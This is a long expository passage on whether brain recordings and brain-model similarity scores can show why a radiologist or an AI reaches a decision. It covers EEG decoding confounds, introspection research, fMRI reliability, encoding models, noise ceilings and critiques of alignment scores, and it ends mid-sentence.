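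In the experiment, each person saw all 50 photographs of one kind in a row, each for half a second, then a blank screen for ten seconds before the next kind. EEG drifts slowly, partly because the skin and the person's alertness change, so recordings made close together tend to be alike. The decoder was trained on most of the recordings from each block of 50 and tested on the rest. It could therefore do well by detecting when a recording was made, without any information about the photograph.

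In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation. The original code was about 93% accurate on the original data, and it did almost as well with a single millisecond of EEG from a random moment during each photograph. A millisecond is too short to show how a brain responds to an image over time. They then recorded a new volunteer looking at the same photographs in shuffled order, and accuracy fell to chance. But when they gave all the photographs in each shuffled block the same made-up label, decoders identified the label almost perfectly.

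Spampinato's team had also claimed that their brain data helped a computer classify images. Li and colleagues replaced the brain data with random numbers whose only information about each image was its category, and the system worked just as well.

Members of the original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that slow drift had inflated the 82.9% accuracy, but they still got about 50% after filtering it out. They argued that Li's volunteer had probably lost attention during a session of more than 23 minutes without reported breaks, while their own sessions lasted about four minutes. They also reasoned that drift should continue while the screen is blank, but when they tried to match the EEG from those pauses to the neighbouring blocks, accuracy was only slightly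 above chance.

| Test of the 40-category decoders (chance is 2.5%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original result, images in blocks | 82.9% |
| Original code and data, run by Li and colleagues | About 93% |
| The same, with slow signals filtered out | 30–32% |
| Original data, tested on a person left out of training | About 3% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, blocks, filtered | About 50% |
| Li and colleagues, shuffled images | About chance |
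| Palazzo and colleagues, shuffled images | About chance |

The 50% figure still comes from images shown in blocks, and each block supplied both training and test trials. Filtering removes only the slowest changes in the signal. Palazzo and colleagues also found that their decoders performed at chance when images were shown in shuffled order, and they attributed this to the weaker brain responses that design produces. They may be partly right, but neither team decoded the 40 categories in the condition that rules out timing as an explanation.

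In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put electrode caps on ten watermelons and recorded from each for more than an hour. They labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had been looking at 40 kinds of image in blocks, and a simple decoder identified the assigned label 88.8% of the time. When they assigned image labels to EEG from people who had been listening to speech and had never seen the images, the decoder identified the label 69.8% of the time. These results show that timing alone can produce accuracy of the size Spampinato originally reported, but they don't prove that all of that accuracy came from timing.

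Recent EEG studies have had similar problems. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined 19 papers that used one EEG dataset, in which each person saw the same 72 images 72 times. At least 18 of the papers had trained and tested decoders on responses to the same images, so a decoder could learn the individual images instead of the categories. The researchers estimated that this inflated accuracy by about 4.5–7.4%. The same method could also "decode" meaningless categories the researchers had invented. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a decoder meant to identify letters from EEG tended to confuse neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, not just letters written with similar movements. The researchers suspected that it was partly decoding when each letter had been recorded.

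Shuffling the scans would be only the hospital's first precaution. If most of the abnormal scans carried the printed label, a decoder could also identify them from the radiologist's response to the label. Researchers would have to test the decoder on new scans in which abnormal scans were no more likely than normal ones to carry the label.

### What people report about their reasons

Asking the radiologist is easier than decoding their brain, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people often give a cause that seems plausible. Their reports will be accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

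In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it could have mattered. Philosophers still argue about the example. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal in this case, so the result doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy.

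In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. This effect is called choice blindness, and later experiments found it with tastes, smells, and political and moral opinions. Giving a sincere but false explanation is called confabulation. The experiment shows that people can confabulate without noticing, but it doesn't show that they were unaware of their reasons when they made the original choice.

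These findings make brain recordings attractive, because a recording doesn't depend on what the person believes about themselves. They also make it hard to check whether a recording has been interpreted correctly. To train a decoder to recognise reasons, researchers need examples in which they already know the reason. If they rely on the radiologist's explanations, the decoder will learn the radiologist's mistakes. If the decoder and the radiologist later disagree, researchers will need other evidence to decide which is right.

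Behaviour can provide some of that evidence. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot, which varied from one choice to the next. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how heavily that person weighted each attribute, then compared the estimates with what the person reported.

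The reports were often accurate. Reported and estimated weights had an average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films (1 would be a perfect match). About half the people in the home experiments had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

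These results are a good reason not to assume that people are usually wrong about why they decide. However, the task made accurate reporting easier because the researchers had described the attributes in words, which no one does for a radiologist looking at a scan. The estimates also describe a person's habits over 100 choices, and someone who generally gives little weight to smoking history may still have relied on it in one of them.

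### How repeatable the measurements are

Even a valid signal is of little use if it changes from one session to the next. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) combined 90 experiments in which about 1,000 people in total repeated a task in a scanner. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if differences between people are the same each time and close to 0 if they are mostly noise. The average was about 0.40. In two further datasets covering 11 common tasks, the values ranged from about 0.07 to 0.49 in the brain areas of most interest.

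This kind of reliability concerns differences between people, such as whether one radiologist's response to tumours is stronger than another's. Scores can be low even if almost everyone responds to a task in the same way, and many tasks are popular with researchers because they produce such uniform responses. In a 2021 reply, *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable, but It Depends on What You Measure*, Kragel and colleagues argued that measures based on patterns across many voxels can be much more reliable than the average activity of one area. Neither paper measured the kind of reliability the hospital would need, which is whether the same radiologist gives the same signal when deciding for the same reason.

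Conclusions from brain scans also depend on how researchers analyse the data. In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same fMRI data from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked each team to test the same nine hypotheses about which brain areas would be active. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and on average about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether a hypothesis was supported. For five of the nine hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a positive result.

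The teams' underlying maps of brain activity were often more alike than their conclusions, so some of the disagreement came from the final steps, such as setting the threshold for calling an area active. A hospital that wanted to use a brain recording as evidence about a disputed diagnosis would have to fix those choices in advance. Otherwise, experts for opposing sides could both use accepted methods and disagree about whether the signal was there.

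### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Better data might not be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that people already understand completely. They simulated the chip running three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and could record every part without noise.

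In one test they disabled the transistors one at a time, the equivalent of a brain-injury study. For some transistors, this stopped just one game from starting. Each of these transistors helps carry out a basic operation that one game happened to need in a way the others didn't, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have concluded that it had "*Donkey Kong* transistors". None of the methods produced the kind of description an engineer would give, with a memory, an arithmetic unit and the simpler circuits that make them up.

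The microprocessor result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that interfere with a system as well as those that only observe it. If interfering with some neurons stopped a radiologist from diagnosing pneumonia, those neurons could be no more specific to pneumonia than the transistors were to *Donkey Kong*. Some methods may work better on a brain than on a microprocessor, though, because brain areas really do specialise.

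Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, responded with a stricter test. By their definition, someone understands a circuit if they can use a short description of it to find the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some other, chosen way. The description must be short so that nobody can pass by simulating the whole circuit and trying every change. They proved that no procedure can do this for every circuit, though it can be done for some, and they worked through several simple examples.

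### What would count as good evidence

To show that a brain signal reflects a reason for a decision, researchers would first have to vary that reason. They could edit chest scans to make two versions that differ only in whether a shadow's edge is smooth or irregular, then show each radiologist one version of each scan, in shuffled order. The signal should differ between smooth and irregular edges. This difference should also appear with new radiologists and new scans, and it should be smaller or absent when a radiologist overlooks the edge.

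The signal should also predict details of the decision. Ritchie and colleagues recommend measuring how similar the brain's responses to different images are, then using a psychological model to predict behaviour from those similarities. For example, when a response lies close to the boundary between two categories, the decision should be slower. fMRI and MEG experiments have found this for everyday objects. Ritchie and colleagues consider such results promising, but not yet enough to settle what the brain represents.

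The strongest evidence would come from changing the signal and seeing the decision change as predicted. In *Cortical Microstimulation Influences Perceptual Judgements of Motion Direction*, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they stimulated small groups of neurons in area V5 that respond to one direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often. In people, the decoders did worse at identifying motion from this same area.

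Brain activity can also track a decision closely without causing it. In *Dissociated Functional Significance of Decision-Related Activity in the Primate Dorsal Stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues studied an area of the parietal lobe whose activity closely tracks a monkey's decision as it forms. When they temporarily silenced this area with a drug, the monkeys judged motion about as well as before. Silencing V5 made them much worse. Someone who had recorded only from the parietal area could easily have mistaken its activity for a cause of the decision.

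A change in the decision is not enough to identify the reason, because stimulating the area that controls the hand could also make a radiologist press the button for "abnormal". The effect would have to be specific to the reason. If a signal stands for the irregular edge, strengthening it should make a radiologist more likely to report a suspicious nodule but no more likely to report a broken rib, and the effect should be smaller on scans where the edge is irrelevant. Nobody can currently run this test on healthy radiologists. The precise methods require surgery, and stimulation from outside the skull affects far more neurons than the few that presumably distinguish one kind of edge from another.

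Much of the work would be possible without a brain recording. If changing the edge of the shadow changes what radiologists decide, that shows their decisions depend on the edge. The recording would add most when nobody can repeat the decision with an edited scan, such as a diagnosis made last week by a radiologist who now remembers the patient. But the hospital would then have to assume that a signal validated on edited scans in an experiment meant the same thing during ordinary work.

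## How a model's activity is compared with brain activity

The second premise of the argument for using brain recordings is that the AI processes a case in a way that corresponds to how the person does. Researchers commonly measure this correspondence in two ways. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the AI's internal states, while representational similarity analysis tests whether inputs that produce similar brain activity also produce similar internal states in the AI.

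### Encoding models

Suppose a radiologist looks at 1,000 chest scans while lying in an fMRI scanner, and the hospital's AI processes the same scans. A researcher could then follow the procedure in a tutorial by Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*:

1. Choose one layer of the AI and copy its internal states for every scan. If the layer holds 4,000 numbers, each scan now has a list of 4,000 numbers.
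2. Choose one voxel in the radiologist's brain. Using 800 of the scans, find weights that turn each list into a prediction of how strongly that voxel responded.
3. Use the same weights to predict the voxel's responses to the other 200 scans.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses to those 200 scans.
5. Repeat this for the other voxels and layers.

A typical fMRI dataset has about 100,000 voxels, so each layer requires about 100,000 separate regressions.

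The second step has a difficulty. With 4,000 weights and only 800 scans, countless sets of weights would fit the recorded responses perfectly, noise included, and most of them would predict new responses badly. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which favours small weights. It finds the weights *w* that minimise

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + α‖*w*‖²

Here *y* lists the voxel's responses to the 800 scans, and *X* is a table with one row for each scan and one column for each number in the layer. The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty α. The solution is

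*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + α*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the layer held only one number *x* per scan, this would reduce to *w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + α). With Σ*xy* = 5 and Σ*x*² = 10, the weight would be 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with a penalty of 10. Researchers choose α by trying several values on part of the training data.

Blood oxygen responds slowly, so for films or speech researchers also enter each number at several delays, such as 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression then estimates how quickly each voxel responds.

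Testing the weights on scans that were not used to fit them guards against mistaking a fit to noise for a real match. But if a researcher tries 40 layers and reports only the highest score on the test scans, that score will be slightly too high, because some of its lead over the others will be luck.

Something that merely correlates with the feature of interest can also predict brain activity well. In a film experiment that Dupré la Tour and colleagues use as an example, labels for what was on screen, such as people and animals, predicted activity even in brain areas that respond to simple motion. Different things move differently, so the labels carried some information about motion. When the researchers added measurements of motion to the same regression, with a separate penalty for each group of predictors, the labels predicted activity only in areas that specialise in categories of things.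 The hospital could similarly add control predictors, such as the brightness of each scan and whether it carries a printed label.

If the prediction still succeeds, the tutorial concludes only that some of the information in the AI's layer is also present in the brain activity.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1 with recorded brain activity, because every recording contains some noise. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, call this limit the noise ceiling. Researchers need it to tell whether a low score is due to a poor match between model and brain or to noise in the recording.

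Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by showing the same input more than once. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes a standard method, using a dataset with three responses to each image. The variance of a voxel's responses has two parts:

σ²(response) = σ²(signal) + σ²(noise)

The noise variance is the variance of a voxel's responses to the same image, averaged over all the images. Subtracting it from the total variance, σ²(response), leaves the signal variance, σ²(signal), which is the variance of the voxel's true response across images. The highest correlation any predictor could reach with single responses is the square root of σ²(signal) / σ²(response).

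Suppose one of the radiologist's voxels has a total variance of 1, of which 0.84 is noise. The signal variance is 0.16, so the ceiling is √0.16, or 0.40. If the AI's layer predicts this voxel with a correlation of 0.30, that may look poor. But a squared correlation is the share of variance that a predictor accounts for, so the AI accounts for 0.09 of the variance out of a possible 0.16:

0.30² / 0.40² = 0.09 / 0.16 ≈ 56%

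The AI therefore accounts for 56% of the explainable variance. These weights did not predict the other 44%, which is a consistent response to the scans.

Some papers divide the correlations without squaring them, which gives 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, for the same result. Readers have to check which version a paper uses before comparing its scores with those from other papers.

Raw correlations are even harder to compare, because they depend on how many responses the researchers averaged. If the radiologist saw each scan ten times and the researchers averaged the responses, the noise variance would fall to 0.084 and the ceiling would rise to about 0.81. The same predictions would then have a correlation of about 0.61 instead of 0.30, but they would still explain 56% of the explainable variance.

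This way of estimating the ceiling has a weakness when applied to decisions, because it counts everything that changes between viewings as noise. If a radiologist overlooks a nodule the first time and notices it the second, the hospital would like to understand the change in their brain activity, but the calculation treats that change as measurement error.

### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis compares a model with the brain without fitting weights. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. For each pair of inputs, the researcher calculates how different the two patterns of brain activity are, often as 1 minus the correlation between them. The researcher does the same with the patterns in one layer of the AI, then checks whether the two sets of differences agree. The researcher therefore doesn't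 have to work out which voxel corresponds to which unit of the AI, as the review *Representational geometry* points out.

Take three chest scans. Scan A shows a nodule and has a printed label in the corner, scan B shows a nodule but has no label, and scan C has a label but shows clear lungs. The distances might be:

| Pair of scans | What they share | Distance in the radiologist's brain | Distance in the AI's layer |
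|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Nodule | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A and C | Label | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B and C | Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The radiologist's brain responds most similarly to the two scans with a nodule, and the AI to the two scans with a label.

To turn this into a score, researchers often compare only the order of the distances, because fMRI may stretch some distances more than others. To calculate one such score, Kendall's tau, they take the distances two at a time and check whether the same one is larger in both the brain and the AI. Here, B–C is larger than both A–B and A–C in the brain and in the AI, but the order of A–B and A–C differs. With two matches and one mismatch, the score is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order throughout and −1 a complete reversal.

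So the score is positive even though the AI groups the scans by their labels. This grouping is obvious from the distances, but not from the score alone.

Three scans are far too few for a real analysis, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of scans. The 92 images in Nili and colleagues' main example give 4,186 pairs. In that example, fMRI recordings of four people showed that a brain area involved in recognising objects separated animals and people from lifeless things, with faces forming a separate group. The distances in many quite different models partly matched the distances in this area. Nili and colleagues consider such a match a very easy test to pass, and recommend comparing many models with each other and with a noise ceiling.

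They estimate this ceiling as a range, based on how closely different people's distances match. For the upper limit, they compare each person's distances with the average for the whole group. This slightly overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person. For the lower limit, they leave that person out of the average.

The two methods can give different results for the same AI. If only 50 of the 4,000 numbers in a layer respond to nodules, an encoding model can give those 50 large weights and the rest small ones. The basic form of representational similarity analysis calculates distances from all 4,000, so the other 3,950 could hide the match between those 50 and brain activity.

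### Listening to a story

Much recent work compares the brain with large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 of these models with existing fMRI recordings of 35 young Mandarin speakers listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*, which lasted about 99 minutes and contained 1,577 sentences. The researchers estimated the response to each sentence in 12 language areas, six on each side of the brain, and used ridge regression to predict it from the activity in each layer of each model.

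Most models made their best predictions from the middle layers rather than the last one. Correlations in individual areas ranged from about −0.05 to 0.15. The thirteen models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) all outperformed BERT, an older model with about 110 million.

Lei and colleagues also reported that models with better comprehension matched the brain better. Across the 13 larger models, the correlation between comprehension and brain scores was 0.60. With so few models, though, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.9.

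The comprehension test is also questionable. It measured how often a model's internal states for a Chinese sentence were closer to the correct English translation than to four alternatives. Random guessing would score 20%. The best model scored 31.4% and the worst scored below 3.4%. Some of the alternatives meant nearly the same as the correct answer. In one example, the only change was from "wild animal" to "wild beast", so a model could fail by recognising that two sentences had the same meaning.

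Researchers also compared five models with versions of them that were trained further to follow instructions. The further-trained versions had higher brain scores, but the researchers described the difference as only a trend towards statistical significance.

The researchers did not report a noise ceiling, which makes the brain scores hard to interpret. A correlation of 0.10 would account for 25% of the explainable variance if the ceiling were 0.20, but only 4% if it were 0.50.

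### Learning a game

Playing a game requires people to make decisions as well as understand what they see. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of people learning simple video games in which coloured squares moved around a grid. Nobody told the players the rules, so they had to discover which colours to collect, push or avoid. The researchers compared the behaviour of 32 players with that of large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. For the brain comparison, they used 21 of the players and seven models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families.

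The researchers gave each model a text description of what the player was seeing and copied its internal states before it produced any output. The encoding models included control predictors for button presses, the game and level, and the passing of time. The researchers tested the predictions on levels left out of the training data.

The strongest models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas and lower ones elsewhere, such as about 0.04 in one frontal area. The researchers also tested AI agents that had learned the games by trial and error, and none exceeded 0.015 in the visual areas. Copies of the language models with random weights scored only one-seventh to one-sixth as high as the trained ones, so the match depended on what the models had learned.

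A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variance in the recording. Botos and colleagues could not calculate a noise ceiling, which estimates how much of the variance is explainable. Each player chose their own moves, so hardly any two people saw the same sequence of events. In one level of the game, the typical player's moves were unique after four steps. People who replayed a level also knew more than they had the first time. The researchers suggest that future experiments have people replay levels they have already mastered.

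The study's most relevant result for explaining decisions is that the brain scores changed little when Botos and colleagues told the models the rules of the games or halved the history of earlier moves. Cutting the history to a tenth lowered the scores only modestly. If the match had come from planning or from gradually working out the rules, both kinds of change should have mattered more. The researchers concluded that the scores reflected how the models represented the current state of the game rather than how they planned or learned.

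Their method made this likely, because they copied the internal states before the models had reasoned about what to do. The models also played badly without written reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of levels when it could reason and 18% when it could not. The comparison therefore left out the processing that accounted for most of the models' success. Similarly, the hospital might learn that an AI represents the contents of a chest scan somewhat as radiologists do, but not whether it reaches a diagnosis in the same way.

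### Making a choice

Most comparisons between AI and the brain have involved even less decision-making. Dupré la Tour and colleagues list what researchers have studied with voxel-by-voxel encoding models: images, films, music and other sounds, word meanings, and stories. Botos and colleagues similarly observe that earlier work with neural networks focused largely on perception. Some newer work has the same emphasis. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped a language model's internal features into 270 clusters and used them to predict brain activity during language comprehension. When they studied decision-making, they aimed to predict people's choices.

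*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to study decisions directly, in this case moral judgements. It used fMRI recordings of people reading short scenarios and rating how moral or immoral an action was on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers fine-tuned several language models on these recordings, on a set of written moral questions called ETHICS, or on both, hoping that the models' internal states would then predict brain activity better.

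The average correlations barely changed:

| Model | No fine-tuning | ETHICS only | ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | Not reported | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.266 | 0.273 |

Fine-tuning on the recordings didn't make the models better at the moral questions either, though the models were small, with fewer than 900 million parameters.

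The researchers had included visual areas as a control, expecting no improvement there, but the models predicted activity in those areas at least as well as in areas linked to moral reasoning. The correlations of about 0.2 were therefore not specific to moral judgement, and might have come largely from people and models reading the same sentences.

Work on choices for reward has been more successful. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than Llama. It also outperformed specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

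They then tested both models on fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a game. In a common version of this game, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then makes a second choice there to try to find treasure. Centaur's internal states predicted the players' brain activity better than Llama's did, even though Binz and colleagues had not trained it on brain data.

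This is some of the best evidence that an AI can become more like people in a task that involves decisions. Training on choices improved the match with the brain, as expected from the second premise. But playing the game also involves reading the screen, remembering earlier results and reacting to rewards. Centaur may have become better at tracking these things, which would improve its predictions of brain activity even if it didn't combine the information into a choice the way people do.

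To separate deciding from seeing, the hospital could use similar-looking borderline scans that a radiologist sometimes calls normal and sometimes abnormal. An encoding model would include the visible features of each scan as control predictors. The researchers would also have to switch the response buttons regularly, so that the radiologist did not always use the same finger to answer "abnormal". If the AI's internal states still helped predict how the radiologist's brain activity differed between the two verdicts, the match would be much harder to attribute to the image alone.

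## What a high or low similarity score shows about a model's decisions

Suppose the hospital's AI gets a high similarity score, with its internal states accounting for 56% of the explainable variance in a radiologist's brain activity, as in the earlier example. The AI may look for the same signs of disease as the radiologist, but the score could also be high for other reasons.

### Predicting brain activity for the wrong reason

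One layer of an AI can carry information about many aspects of the input. An encoding model will use whatever part of that information helps to predict brain activity. For example, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes research with language models trained only on text. Their internal states predicted activity in the auditory cortex, which tracks the sounds of speech, even though the models had never processed sound.

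Word length explained this. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so information about spelling helped predict the response to speech. When Toneva's team disrupted the model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. The researchers caught the problem only because the auditory cortex is fairly well understood. A similar coincidence could go unnoticed in the brain areas that matter most for a diagnosis.

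Even a match that involves the right feature may not reveal what the AI's decision rests on, because a network can carry information that it doesn't use. Imagine a layer with just two numbers for each scan: *n*, the strength of the evidence for a nodule, and *t*, which is 1 if the scan has a printed label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one of the radiologist's voxels responds only to nodules, while the AI decides only by the label:

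Predicted brain activity = 1 × *n* + 0 × *t*

AI's score for "abnormal" = 0 × *n* + 1 × *t*

The encoding model predicts the voxel perfectly, even though the nodule has no effect on the AI's decision. Researchers choose the first pair of weights to fit the brain recording. The second pair comes from the AI's training and doesn't affect the similarity score.

### How much the model adds

Researchers can at least find out how much of a match simple features explain. In the earlier example, the noise ceiling was 0.40 and the AI's internal states predicted the voxel with a correlation of 0.30. Suppose that control predictors, such as the brightness of the scan and the presence of a label, reach 0.28 without the AI, and that the two together reach 0.31. The AI then adds

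(0.31² − 0.28²) / 0.40² = (0.0961 − 0.0784) / 0.16 ≈ 11%

of the explainable variance, instead of the 56% it seemed to account for. Put another way, the controls account for about 80% of what the AI predicted.

The other 45% of the explainable variance that the AI predicted is ambiguous, because the controls predict it too. If diseased lungs look brighter on a scan, brightness could predict brain activity that comes from recognising disease. So 11% is a cautious estimate of the AI's contribution and 56% is a generous one.

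In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from three experiments. GPT2-XL, an early language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one of the experiments. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain relies on prediction to understand language.

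Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same recordings. The original analysis had allowed sentences from one passage to appear in both the training and test data, which caused the same timing problem that had inflated the accuracy of EEG decoders. Hadidi and colleagues made predictors that contained no information about language, only about which sentences were close together. These predictors did about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three experiments.

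On whole passages or stories left out of training, those predictors scored zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero. Among models that take context into account, those that were better at predicting the next word were no longer better at predicting brain activity.

The next analysis used fairer control predictors: the position of a word or sentence, the rate at which words arrived and, for one experiment, a fixed list of numbers representing each word's meaning regardless of context.

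| Experiment | Share of GPT2-XL's prediction that the controls account for | Where GPT2-XL adds a significant amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reading short passages (fMRI) | Over 85% | About 3.4% of voxels |
| Reading single sentences (ECoG) | Over 80% | About 4.7% of electrodes |
| Listening to stories (fMRI) | Nearly 100% | None of the brain regions |

These controls may have absorbed some real language processing. In the ECoG experiment, activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning, so a predictor for position in the sentence would also capture some of that processing.

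GPT2-XL predicts brain activity surprisingly well even with random weights, but position and word rate accounted for over 98% of its score. This weakens some researchers' earlier suggestion that the model's design makes it brain-like. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues), explains how a random network can contain such information. One of the network's first steps turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average. When researchers add these up over all the words in a sentence, the total grows with the length of the sentence.

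Random networks can score well in vision too. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares image-recognition networks with human fMRI recordings. At high evaluation resolution, untrained networks matched the first visual area (V1) better than networks trained in the standard way. The untrained networks sorted images into ten categories with 10% accuracy, which is chance, while the trained ones reached 75%. A network can therefore resemble part of the visual system without being able to classify images.

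### Testing against many controls

A researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set a much higher bar. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, used recordings from two experiments with electrodes inside the skull and one with MEG, in which people watched films or listened to stories or a podcast. To pass, a language model had to do all of the following:

- predict brain activity better than simple features and better than the best of several deliberately meaningless alternatives, such as random numbers or the model's own internal states shifted in time
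- reproduce the pattern of relationships among different recording sites
- predict worse when Jia removed a particular kind of information, such as how surprising each word was, and specifically for the brain responses linked to it
- come close enough to the similarity between one brain recording and another.

None of the 146 combined results passed. The test could give a positive result, because an artificial signal Jia planted in simulated data passed every stage. In one experiment, recordings from different sessions also matched each other well enough to pass the test of relationships among sites.

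This is weaker evidence against language models than it sounds. Before Jia applied the controls, only 35 of the 414 first-stage comparisons had a positive score, so most had no match for the controls to explain. The six models were small, with at most about 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 combined results came from the MEG experiment. The method also favours the controls because it picks the best of several noisy alternatives, one of which is likely to score well by luck.

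A month later, Jia's *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) reported a milder result from the same three experiments. With eight models, 67 of 432 results passed the prediction test, all from electrodes inside the skull, but the average correlations for the three experiments were 0.006, 0.003 and almost exactly zero. Before the controls, about half of the 11,232 individual scores were positive, roughly as expected if scores were scattered around zero. These recordings and models are therefore a poor test of whether a strong match would remain after good controls.

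### When different models tie

Another problem with strong matches is that very different models can have them. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. The models' training tasks included recognising objects, matching images with captions, filling in missing parts of videos and estimating the three-dimensional shape of a scene. For most brain areas, several models scored too close to the best one to be told apart from it. The best encoding models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

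The researchers then compared a visual area in one person's brain with every visual area in another person's, which gave a list of similarity scores. The scores varied because activity in one visual area resembles activity in some areas more than in others. These lists were very similar from person to person, so a model that truly resembled the first area should produce the same list.

Every model fell short of the agreement between people, and some of the models with the highest ordinary scores did particularly badly. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for predicting brain activity without being a good model of how the brain works. For the hospital, this means that two AI systems with the same similarity score could process chest scans quite differently.

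### What the scores can still do

The critics don't claim the scores are worthless. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 language studies that used other brain recordings and found only one that mixed training and test data in the same way. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that better next-word predictors match the brain better. Even in the three experiments they reanalysed, models that take context into account consistently outperformed models that give each word a fixed meaning.

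The basic correlation is also robust. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) still found it after compressing the models' internal states to fewer numbers, so the correlation is not due merely to how many numbers a layer holds. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a consistent match between models and brain measurements for Mandarin, English and French, but does not establish which of a model's computations is responsible.

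Similarity scores can rank broad types of model, but finer rankings are less reliable. When Hadidi and colleagues left out the fixed word meanings, a model's rank in one experiment was usually a poor predictor of its rank in another.

There is also evidence that the information a model shares with the brain matters to its abilities. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained small language models to become worse at predicting brain activity while staying equally good at predicting text. They added a second output that predicted fMRI recordings of people reading stories, then reversed its training signal so that the model learned to remove from its internal states whatever helped with that prediction. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but shuffled the order of the recordings, so that there was no real link between the recordings and the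 text to remove.

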